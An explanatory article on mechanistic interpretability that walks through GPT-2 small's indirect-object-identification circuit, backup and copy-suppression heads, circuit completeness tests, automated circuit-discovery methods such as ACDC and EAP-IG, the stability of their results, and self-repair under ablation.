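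The table lists the circuit's heads in the order the model runs them. Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, with both numbers counted from zero.

| Class | Heads | Acts at | Attends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" |
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" |
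| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Mary" |
| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | one or both names |

These add up to 26, although Wang and colleagues give 28 in the abstract on the ICLR 2023 conference page.

### Copying the name

The researchers started at the end of the model, patching each head's output along its direct path to the logits to find heads that changed the logit difference. The three name movers increased it. At the final "to", these heads attend mainly to "Mary", and their OV matrices map a name's vector to an output that raises that name's logit. The more a name mover attends to a name, the more it raises that name's logit.

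A head like this would copy "John" too if it attended there. The choice between the two names therefore has to come from whatever directs the name movers' attention, so Wang and colleagues next patched earlier heads along their routes to the name movers' queries. Four heads had a large effect. When they patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They called these four S-inhibition heads, because the heads normally reduce attention to the subject, "John".

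### Two signals about the repeated name

The S-inhibition heads attend from the final "to" to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. They might pass on the name (avoid "John") or a location (avoid the second of the two names). To separate these, Wang and colleagues ran the model on the original sentence but replaced the four heads' output with their output on a different sentence. Their choice of that sentence let them change the repeated name (the token signal), its location (the position signal) or both.

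The table gives an example sentence for each case, but the results are averages over the whole dataset. The logit difference is always the original answer's score minus the original subject's.

| Source of the S-inhibition heads' output | Token signal | Position signal | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John | original | original | 3.55 |
| Susan and Tom … Tom | unrelated | original | 2.45 |
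| John and Mary … Mary | inverted | original | 1.77 |
| John and Mary … John | original | inverted | −0.99 |
| Tom and Susan … Tom | unrelated | inverted | −1.96 |
| Mary and John … Mary | inverted | inverted | −3.16 |

In the bottom row, the model prefers "John" almost as strongly as it originally preferred "Mary", although nobody has changed the sentence it is reading. The six results fit a simple sum quite well:

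$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

Here $p$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and $t$ is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, unrelated or inverted token signal. The average error is 7% of the original logit difference. The position signal affects the logit difference more than twice as much as the token signal does.

*Talking Heads* (2024), a study of how heads in different layers communicate, gives further evidence for the position signal. Scaling a single component of an inhibition head's output was alone enough to switch the mover head's attention to the other name. The component seems to carry one bit of information, which is whether to avoid the first name or the second. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, also tried to separate the two signals in the four S-inhibition heads.

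Wang and colleagues could not say exactly what the position signal encodes. They guessed that it was mostly the distance between the two occurrences of "John", because adding text at the start of the sentence, which leaves this distance unchanged, barely changed the logit difference (3.57 instead of 3.56). Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found a better explanation in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's output as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They deleted these features one at a time in layer 5, which contains some of the induction heads, and found three that noticeably affected the logit difference. All three responded to repeated words that had earlier stood just before or after "and".

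They then tested the idea without the autoencoder. They replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with those from a sentence that had different names and extra text at the start and between the two occurrences of the repeated name, but kept that name on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of its logit difference, measured against zeroing those outputs. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it kept 43%. So the circuit relies heavily on the word "and" in these templates, a cue that doesn't appear in the algorithm a person would write down. The 43% it kept suggests either that "alongside" partly works as the same cue or that other cues contribute.

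### Detecting the repetition

The S-inhibition heads carry information about the location of the first "John" but attend to the second, so some earlier head must already have moved that information to the second "John". Wang and colleagues looked for such heads by patching paths into the S-inhibition heads' values, and found four with a clear effect.

Two of the four heads, 0.1 and 3.0, are the main duplicate-token heads and attend from the second "John" to the first. The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, behave like induction heads, attending from the second "John" to "went", the word that followed "John" the first time. On repeated random text, an induction head's output makes the word it attends to the likely next word, but in this circuit the S-inhibition heads use the output as a pointer to where "John" first occurred. The researchers didn't investigate how the pointer works. Patching into the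 S-inhibition heads' keys identified three more heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, whose attention follows the same two patterns less cleanly.

An induction head needs a previous-token head to record at "went" that the preceding word was "John". The researchers therefore patched the paths into the induction heads' keys at "went" and found heads 2.2 and 4.11, which attend mostly to the previous token.

The researchers checked these labels on 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five with the strongest induction pattern, and 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three that attended most to an earlier copy of the current token. Head 0.10 did not stand out on this test. The researchers did not examine the weights of the duplicate-token and induction heads, as Elhage and colleagues had done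 for induction heads in their small models, so the evidence for these two classes comes from attention patterns and patching.

Patching also showed that the duplicate-token and induction heads supply the position signal and hardly any of the token signal. Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' output with their output on sentences with an altered position signal. The logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as it did when they patched the S-inhibition heads directly. Changing the names but not their positions caused less than 8% of that drop. The S-inhibition heads can presumably read the name directly from the second "John", since they attend there anyway.

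### Heads that push the wrong way

The search for heads that write to the logits also found two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, that lower the score of the right answer. Like the name movers, they attend to "Mary". Removing both from the 26-head circuit raises its logit difference from 3.10 to 4.07.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains why training would produce such heads, based on a study of head 10.7 on ordinary web text. If earlier layers predict a word that has occurred in the prompt, the head attends back to that word and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for instance, earlier layers predict "love" again, and suppressing it makes "war" more likely. On the IOI sentences, the name movers predict "Mary", which has also occurred before, so the head lowers the logit of the right answer. The effect is too weak to change which name the model predicts.

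McDougall and colleagues measured how much of the head's behavior is copy suppression by removing everything else it does. Copy suppression alone accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions. This is unusually strong evidence of a head's role because it covers a broad sample of text, not just a set of templates. The researchers don't fully explain when the head suppresses a word or how strongly.

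### The backup heads

Several heads in each class seem to do the same job, so Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once to check whether they had missed any others. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads now wrote the answer to the logits, and the negative heads suppressed it less, with one of them, head 10.7, starting to promote it.

The researchers labelled eight of these other heads backup name movers. They used a cut-off of 2% of the logit difference, which they call arbitrary, and excluded heads already in another class. Four of the eight behave much like name movers in the intact model. Two attend equally to both names and copy both, one attends more to the first "John", and one attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit.

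Part of the compensation follows from copy suppression. If no head is predicting "Mary", the negative heads have nothing to suppress. McDougall and colleagues compared every later head's contribution before and after removing the name movers, and attributed 39% of the total compensation to the two negative heads. The backup heads compensate by attending more to the name that the name movers would have copied, and copying it themselves. From the weights, it appears that the name movers' output normally makes the backup heads attend less to that name.

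Wang and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 small developed backup heads because it was trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network and so could favor having spare components. But McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression, in a weaker form, in models trained without dropout. The part of the compensation that comes from copy suppression therefore doesn't depend on dropout, though the backup heads still might.

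More recent work confirms that the backup heads matter. In a replication, Gong, Lu and colleagues (*Conditional Co-Ablation*, 2026) found that removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.28 from 2.57, or about 11%. Removing the eight backup heads as well lowered it by 1.9 times the sum of the heads' individual effects. They also ranked every head by how much more its removal mattered once the name movers were gone. The top-ranked heads were mostly the known backups. When they removed the name movers but held the top-ranked heads at their normal output, the logit difference fell sharply, so the model's resilience depends on these heads changing their output.

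Whether they "switch on" is less clear. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensating components already oppose the signal in the intact model. They vary the strength $\lambda$ of an earlier component's signal, from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (inverted), and measure how much a later component $r$ contributes to the right answer:

$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

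An invented head with $\text{own}_r=0.1$ and $\gamma_r=-0.3$ contributes −0.2 when the signal is normal and 0.1 when it is absent. An ordinary ablation compares only these two values, so a dormant head seems to have become active, even though the head follows the same rule in both cases. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed a linear rule of this kind, all with negative slopes. This fits the finding of McDougall and colleagues that name movers reduce the backup heads' attention in the intact model. The other three heads may need a different explanation.

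### Completeness and minimality

Ablating every attention head outside the circuit leaves a logit difference of 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56. This isn't enough to show that the circuit is complete, because a circuit without the backup heads could match the intact model and still fail to predict what the model does when a name mover is ablated.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that contains two identical circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, running in parallel. Either one can produce the behaviour alone. Suppose the logit difference is 3 if at least one circuit works and 0 if neither does. A researcher who finds only $C_1$ will measure a logit difference of 3, the same as the full model's, so $C_1$ is perfectly faithful even though it leaves out half the mechanism.

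The omission becomes visible if the researcher removes the same heads from the circuit and from the model. Taking $C_1$ away from the circuit leaves nothing, with a score of 0, while the model still has $C_2$ and scores 3. A circuit $C$ is complete if this gap is small for every subset $K$ of its heads:

$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

where $F$ is the mean logit difference, $M$ is the full model and $\setminus K$ means "with the heads in $K$ removed".

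Minimality is the requirement that every head in the circuit does something. Removing one head and looking for a drop doesn't work here, because in a circuit that contains both $C_1$ and $C_2$, no single head would make a difference. So for each head $v$, there only has to be some set $K$ of other heads for which the following difference is large:

$$|F(C\setminus (K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|$$

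For a head in $C_1$, the obvious choice of $K$ is $C_2$. With $C_2$ removed, removing the head as well lowers the score from 3 to 0.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes the same problem in terms of logic gates. If two inputs feed a component through an OR gate, either input alone has the full effect, so a circuit can omit one and still be faithful. If their effects add up, or if the component needs both, omitting one makes the circuit less faithful.

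The IOI circuit passes the minimality test, though some heads barely pass. With suitable choices of $K$, each head changes the logit difference by at least 1% of the model's total. Duplicate-token head 0.1 changes it by 1.30, and backup head 9.0 by 0.04.

Completeness is much harder to establish. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so the researchers could test only a sample. The gap was small for random subsets and for whole classes of heads. But when they built subsets one head at a time to maximize the gap, it reached 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference. The worst subsets mixed classes, such as one that combined two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. It is not clear from these subsets what the circuit is missing.

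Faithfulness is a poor guide to whether a circuit is complete. Removing the negative heads, the backup heads and the three less clear-cut early heads from the 26-head circuit leaves 13 heads. This smaller circuit comes within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit misses it by 0.46, so the smaller one is more faithful. But when the researchers remove whole classes of heads from both the model and the smaller circuit, the model keeps working and the circuit doesn't. On the subsets of heads chosen to expose gaps, however, the two circuits do about equally badly. Adding the backup heads fixed the problem the researchers knew about but left others. Gong and colleagues also got a partial improvement when they added the heads their method selected to an incomplete circuit, which cut its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24 on their measure.

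### A test with a second "Mary"

If the model finds the answer by avoiding the name that occurs twice, it should make more mistakes when the answer is repeated too. To test this, Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the clause in which John gives Mary the drink. For comparison, they inserted the same kind of sentence about John.

| Sentences | Logit difference | Probability of the right name | Wrong name preferred |
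|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 0.49 | 0.7% |
| Extra sentence about John | 3.64 | 0.59 | 0.4% |
| Extra sentence about Mary | 1.23 | 0.36 | 23.4% |

The comparison rules out the possibility that any extra sentence disrupts the model. Repeating "Mary" does the damage, as the circuit predicts.

But the model still preferred the right name in more than three-quarters of these cases. If it simply removed every repeated name, it would have none left to output. The S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as to the second "John", which never happens in the original templates, and the researchers did not trace what happens next. They also concede that someone could have come up with these sentences without knowing the circuit. The test therefore supports the claim that the model uses repetition, but it is much weaker evidence about the particular heads.

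### What the circuit leaves out

The circuit contains only attention heads. Wang and colleagues focused on them because the task requires moving information between positions, which MLP layers can't do. They left all 12 MLP layers running as normal in their experiments, so the 87% measures the performance of the 26 heads together with those layers.

The MLP layers are essential. Ablating the first one reverses the sign of the logit difference, so the model prefers the wrong name. Ablating any other single MLP layer does little, but ablating all eleven others together lowers the logit difference to −1.1. The first layer probably matters because it completes the model's representation of each word; McDougall and colleagues treat its output as the word's effective embedding. Nobody has an equally simple account of what the other eleven contribute. The circuit explains how information about names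 moves through the model, but not how the MLP layers transform it. The researchers who described the circuit also say they don't understand the S-inhibition heads' attention patterns or the effects of layer normalisation.

### How small can an IOI circuit be?

Twenty-six heads seems like a lot for such a simple rule. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models only on a symbolic version of the task. Each input consists of a start marker, two different names, a repeat of one of them and a separator, and the model must output the name that was not repeated. With six possible names, there are 60 such sequences. The models had no MLP layers or layer normalisation, and their residual stream had only eight dimensions.

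A single layer with one head failed. It attended about equally to both names and gave each a probability of about 50%. A single layer with two heads solved the task perfectly. One head copies both names, which adds roughly "right name + wrong name" to the residual stream. The other attends to the repeated name and to the one that did not repeat, and adds roughly "right name − wrong name". In the sum, the wrong name cancels out:

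$$(\text{right}+\text{wrong})+(\text{right}-\text{wrong})=2\times\text{right}$$

The real heads' roles overlap somewhat, since the contrasting head also contributes part of the sum. When Adhikari trained the same model without positional information, its accuracy dropped to about 70%. A model with two layers of one head each did about as well as the two-head model but used a different method, in which the second layer depends on the first layer's output.

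Every training batch contained all 60 sequences, so the perfect score doesn't show that the model could handle a name or sentence pattern that wasn't in its training data. The names also always appear in the same positions, whereas GPT-2 small has to find them in sentences of varying length and wording. Adhikari suggests that circuits in large models may be more complicated than a task requires because the same model has to do many other tasks.

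Kissane and colleagues examined all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small and estimated that about 90% of them have at least two unrelated roles. For example, head 10.2 is a backup name mover in the IOI circuit, but it also copies digits from earlier in the text and helps complete web addresses. Ablating it hurt performance on each of the last two tasks more than ablating any other head in its layer.

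## How are circuits found automatically, and how stable are the results?

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by hand, using each round of patching to decide which heads to examine next. Testing every connection, or edge, this way isn't practical. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, because every component takes input from every earlier one, and each head has separate inputs for its queries, keys and values. In larger models, the number of edges grows much faster than the number of components, and each test takes longer.

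Researchers have therefore automated the search for edges. They must still choose the behaviour, the prompts and the metric, and work out what each component does. The automated methods recover a good part of the circuits found by hand, but their results can change a lot with the settings and the sample of prompts.

### Removing edges one at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which starts with the whole model and deletes edges, working backwards from the output:

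1. Choose a threshold $\tau$, run the model on counterfactual prompts and store the output of every component.
2. Take one edge into the current component and replace what it carries with the stored counterfactual value.
3. Measure how far the predictions are now from those of the full model. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ.
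4. If the divergence rose by less than $\tau$, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise restore it.
5. Repeat for the component's other edges, then move back to the next component, keeping all earlier deletions in place.

Suppose $\tau$ is 0.05 and the divergence so far is 0.20. If removing an edge raises the divergence by 0.02, to 0.22, the edge is removed. If removing the next edge would raise it by 0.09, to 0.31, that edge stays. Because the threshold applies to each deletion separately, many small increases can still add up to a large error.

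ACDC runs the model at least once per edge. On 50 IOI sentences from a single template, it took Conmy and colleagues eight minutes on a data-centre GPU, even with each head's three inputs merged into one. Some ACDC searches that kept more than a tenth of the edges took several hours.

### Estimating all the edges at once

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the individual patches with an estimate. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), uses the gradient of the metric, which gives the effect of a very small change in a component's input. The score of an edge from sender $u$ to receiver $v$ is

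$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \nabla_v L$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the sender's outputs on the clean and counterfactual prompts, and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the metric $L$ with respect to the receiver's input on the clean prompt. Two forward passes give all the outputs and one backward pass gives all the gradients, however many edges there are. Researchers then keep the edges with the largest scores, ignoring the sign so that edges that work against the right answer can also be included.

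The formula assumes that the metric changes linearly as the sender's output moves from one value to the other, which is often a poor assumption. On one task in a four-layer model, Syed and colleagues found that EAP scores explained only about a quarter of the variation in the true patching effects ($R^2 = 0.27$).

The estimate misses an edge's effect entirely where the gradient is zero. For example, an edge might have an activation of 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual one, with a metric that rises from 0 to 3 as the activation goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. Patching the edge changes the metric by −3, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero.

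Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed this with EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients. They blend the embeddings of the two prompts in several proportions and average the gradient over the blends:

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)$$

$x$ and $x'$ are the embeddings of the clean and counterfactual prompts, and $m$ is the number of steps (5 in the paper). If the activation in the example moves evenly between the prompts, the five steps fall at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The gradient is 3 at the first two steps and zero at the others, so it averages 1.2 and the score is −2 × 1.2 = −2.4, which is much closer to −3.

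Hanna and colleagues compared the two methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as EAP circuits on all six, and far more faithful on subject–verb agreement, where EAP circuits were completely unfaithful below 1,000 edges. EAP had scored the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP layer too low, and little else in the circuit works without that edge. But on IOI, both methods levelled off at about 0.6 faithfulness, while circuits based on real patching quickly passed 0.8.

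### Learning a mask

A third approach treats the search as a training problem. In subnetwork probing, which Conmy and colleagues adapted for circuits, each component gets a number between 0 and 1. The component passes on its clean output at 1, its counterfactual output at 0, and a blend of the two in between. Gradient descent adjusts all the numbers together to keep the model's predictions close to the original while switching off as many components as possible. Researchers then round each number to 0 or 1. Newer versions assign the numbers to edges instead of components.

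*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes IBCircuit, a variant that doesn't need counterfactual prompts. It learns a mask over components while penalizing the information that passes through.

| Method | Cost | What it approximates |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | At least one forward pass per edge | Uses real patches, but searches greedily, so each decision depends on earlier ones |
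| EAP | Two forward passes and one backward pass | Treats the effect of a patch as a straight line |
| EAP-IG | About five times as much as EAP | Averages the slope over five points between the prompts |
| Mask learning | Many training steps (1,000 passes through the data by default in IBCircuit) | Replaces a yes-or-no choice with a sliding scale, then rounds |

### The test tasks and the greater-than circuit

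Besides IOI, arithmetic and entity binding (naming the object in one of several boxes), researchers mostly test these methods on four tasks:

- **Greater-than:** complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year.
- **Sequence copying:** complete "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley".
- **Docstring:** name the next argument in the documentation of a Python function.
- **Subject–verb agreement:** continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb.

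Attention heads can copy the answer to an IOI prompt from the prompt itself, but the greater-than sentence about the war contains neither "18" nor the information that 18 is more than 17.

Hanna, Liu and Variengien worked out the circuit by hand in GPT-2 small in 2023. They measured the total probability of valid endings minus that of invalid ones, which for this sentence is

$$\sum_{y=18}^{99} p(y) \;-\; \sum_{y=00}^{17} p(y)$$

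The counterfactual prompts used a start year ending in "01", so almost any ending would be valid. As Conmy and colleagues describe the result, early components respond to the "17" in the original start year, attention heads in the middle layers pass on information about the start year, and the last few MLP layers raise the probability of endings above 17. The MLP layers therefore carry out the comparison. In a reconstruction with 262 edges, the circuit reached a probability difference of 72%, compared with 84% for the full model.

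Unlike the IOI circuit, this one includes MLP layers. The ordering of the numbers must come from the model's weights, which makes this task a little closer to recalling a fact than IOI is.

### Do the methods find the known circuits?

On IOI, ACDC returned a circuit with nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found. On greater-than, it kept 68 edges, all from the hand-found circuit and covering all five types of component. So everything it found was right, but it left out most of each circuit, including the negative name movers in IOI.

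Conmy and colleagues also compared ACDC's results with known circuits across a range of thresholds. They summarised each comparison as the area under a curve that plots correctly included edges against wrongly included ones. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and random guessing would score 0.5.

| Task | KL divergence, counterfactual values | Task's own metric, counterfactual values | KL divergence, zeros |
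|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Greater-than | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Docstring | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 |

The scores in the first column are good, but two reasonable-sounding changes bring some scores close to chance. Part of the problem with metrics such as the logit difference is that a search can push them too far. On IOI, some circuits reached a logit difference of over 15, several times that of the full model.

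Syed and colleagues found that EAP matched the hand-found circuits better than ACDC on two of these three tasks. EAP's estimates are crude, but it only has to rank the important edges above the rest, which is easier than estimating their effects accurately. Syed and colleagues suggest running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges, which worked better than EAP alone on the docstring task. All these comparisons treat the hand-found circuits as correct, although the people who found them reported gaps.

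The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, *MIB*, measures faithfulness at many circuit sizes instead of relying on hand-found circuits. It uses the area under the resulting curve, so a method can't do well just by picking a favourable size. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects both worked particularly well in a competition on the benchmark.

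Seth and colleagues ran six methods on IOI in GPT-2 small to validate CircuitKIT, their software library. EAP-GP is a version of EAP-IG that adaptively chooses its path between the two prompts. CD-T tracks which part of each activation is relevant to the answer, without using gradients. The two faithfulness columns differ in whether counterfactual values or zeros replace everything outside the circuit.

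| Method | Faithfulness, counterfactual values | Faithfulness, zeros | Known heads in its top 15 components | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 | 66 |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 | 87 |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10 | 140 |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2 | 3,322 |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 5 | 63 |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 | 25 |

Seth and colleagues point out that this is not a general ranking. They attribute ACDC's poor result to the test, which forced its set of edges into a fixed number of whole components. The perfect scores are also less impressive than they look, because in a Llama model the same setting kept 371 of 528 components (70%), and a circuit that large should be able to do most of what the model does.

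CD-T scored zero partly because the list of known IOI components contains only heads, while twelve of CD-T's top 15 components were MLP layers. It could have scored three at most. Ranking the MLP layers highly isn't obviously a mistake, since they are essential to IOI.

### Thresholds and the order of removal

The circuit that ACDC returns depends heavily on the threshold $\tau$. At 0.0575, Conmy and colleagues got the nine-head IOI circuit. At about 0.004, they got a 443-edge circuit that included the negative heads but also several heads that Wang and colleagues had not identified. The method does not determine which threshold is right.

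The order of removal matters when either of two heads is enough for the task, because ACDC can delete the first one it tries and then has to keep the second. Gradient methods can miss both, because a small change to either head has no effect while the other is working. In a toy model built this way, ACDC found one of the two heads and an older gradient-based method found neither. In a real model, Conmy and colleagues got better results on sequence copying by going through each layer's heads in increasing order.

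### Different samples of prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treated a circuit as an estimate from limited data and measured how much it varies. When they computed exact patching effects in GPT-2 small, an edge's effect typically varied between prompts by about half its average size. With edge attribution patching (EAP), the variation was often larger than the average.

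Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise, and the strongest edges should stay at the top. But a small change in the scores can still add or remove edges near the circuit's cut-off. Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, with repeats allowed, and ran EAP-IG on each. Across three models and three tasks, pairs of the resulting circuits had an average edge overlap of only 0.56. Overlap was higher, at about 0.8, when they generated new prompts or paraphrased the old ones. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its overlap under resampling is above 0.8.

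Changing the method's settings could have an even larger effect. On the greater-than task in a one-billion-parameter Llama model, two versions of EAP-IG produced circuits of 28 and 10 edges that shared only three edges. Each circuit disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts. Some of the other comparisons are less informative because the circuits were poor. On IOI in the same model, every version produced a circuit of at most 12 edges that disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so it isn't surprising that these circuits differed from one another.

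Seth and colleagues reported much better stability for EAP-IG, with overlaps of 0.80 to 0.92 across six models and two tasks. But they compared whole components and kept about 70% of them. Two random selections of that size would have an overlap of about 0.54 (0.49/0.91), whereas two of 1% of a model's edges would have almost none.

Some of the instability comes from the estimates and is fixable. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, point out that EAP-IG gives all its steps equal weight, as if the sender's output changed evenly between the two prompts. Their method, CEAP, weights each gradient by how much the output actually changed during that step:

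$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}\,\left(a^{k+1}-a^{k}\right)$$

where $M$ is the metric, $x^k$ is the input at step $k$ of $K$, and $a^k$ is the edge's activation there. On different samples of 1,000 prompts, CEAP circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG circuits, and often more. It doesn't remove the variation that comes from averaging over differently worded prompts.

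### When a larger circuit scores far worse

A circuit can also look good on average and terrible on a single prompt. Wu and colleagues measure unfaithfulness as the distance of the faithfulness score from its ideal value of 1:

$$U = \left|\,1 - \frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{model}}}\,\right|$$

where $Q$ is the change in the metric between the counterfactual and the clean prompt. On one subject–verb agreement prompt in GPT-2 small, a circuit of just 31 edges had an unfaithfulness of 0.267. When they allowed more edges, it shot up to around 80.

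The main reason is a denominator close to zero, the problem that Barez and colleagues warn about. Suppose the full model barely reacts to the difference between two prompts, with a $Q$ of 0.001. A small circuit with a $Q$ of 0.00073 has an unfaithfulness of 0.27. Adding an edge that contributes 0.08 towards the right answer, without the edge that cancels it out in the full model, raises the circuit's $Q$ to about 0.081 and its unfaithfulness to about 80. On a prompt where the full model has a $Q$ of 0.8, the same error of 0.08 would give an unfaithfulness of only 0.1.

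These numbers are invented, but in Wu and colleagues' data, extreme scores did mostly occur on prompts where the model's own $Q$ was close to zero. The absolute error tended to be smaller on those prompts, so the circuits weren't failing badly there. The same thing happened when they searched for a separate circuit for each prompt, so averaging over prompts can't be the main cause.

They also found that the edges outside the circuit matter relatively more on these prompts. The contributions of the most important edges grow much more than those of the minor ones when the model reacts strongly. The many minor edges therefore make up a larger share of the total when it reacts weakly, and a circuit of the same size leaves more out.

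Faithfulness can also mislead a search when the score has no denominator. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits from EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and a mask-learning method, on four tasks in pretrained language models. It scored faithfulness by KL divergence, which involves no such division, then checked how well each circuit reproduced the model's behaviour on new prompts, mostly by counting matching answers. In 13–24% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on the new prompts. Some disagreement is expected, since two distributions can be close and still have different top answers, but the choice of ablation can make it much worse. In a separate test on greater-than, which used edited versions of the hand-found circuit, the share of wrongly ranked pairs rose from 4% when ablating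 with counterfactual values to 53% when ablating with zeros.

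## Does a faithful circuit identify the mechanism?

Suppose a search avoids these problems and returns a small circuit that matches the full model on every prompt. This faithfulness test shows only that the circuit can produce the behaviour when researchers ablate everything else. To conclude that the model does the task this way, researchers also need to know that the intact model relies on this circuit and that no very different circuit would have passed the same test.

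Removing a component is the obvious way to check whether a model relies on it, but the result is harder to interpret than one might expect.

### Self-repair

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a named player plays. They measured each layer's importance by its direct effect and its total effect. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the logit of the model's answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when researchers ablate the layer and let everything after it respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though it should be at least as large because later layers build on earlier ones.

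The reason was self-repair. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which often lower the answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. So, as with GPT-2 small's backup name movers, a small ablation effect doesn't show that a component is unimportant. DeepMind trained the Chinchilla model without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation for self-repair.

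*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found self-repair on ordinary text when single attention heads were removed, in models of several families and sizes. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. The amount varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the model overcompensated, so researchers can't apply a standard correction to their ablation results.

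Some of this repair happens without any component taking over. Before a transformer computes its logits, layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, which scales up everything that remains. If $S$ and $S'$ are the factors before and after the ablation, and no other component changes, the logit changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

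In an invented example with a logit of 10, a head with a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02, the logit changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.50, so rescaling alone removes nearly 40% of the expected loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair.

Compensation also occurs in intact models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, layers partly cancel what the previous layer added. This happens on nearly all tokens in ordinary runs, and the size of the correction depends on the size of the earlier contribution. Ablating a layer in such a model also removes the next layer's correction, so some apparent repair may be normal processing. Ahmad and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the compensating heads in GPT-2 small, although GPT-2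 is one of the two families where Patrawala and colleagues did not see this cancellation.

### Formal tests of published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the idea of a good circuit into three strict statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each score higher than the other on about half the prompts (between 40% and 60%, with the tolerance they chose).
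- **Independence:** after researchers knock out the circuit, the remaining model's score on a prompt should be unrelated to the full model's score.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers have added to the circuit.

They applied the tests to four circuits that researchers had found by hand and two in models made with Tracr. Tracr compiles a written program into transformer weights, so the correct circuit is known in advance.

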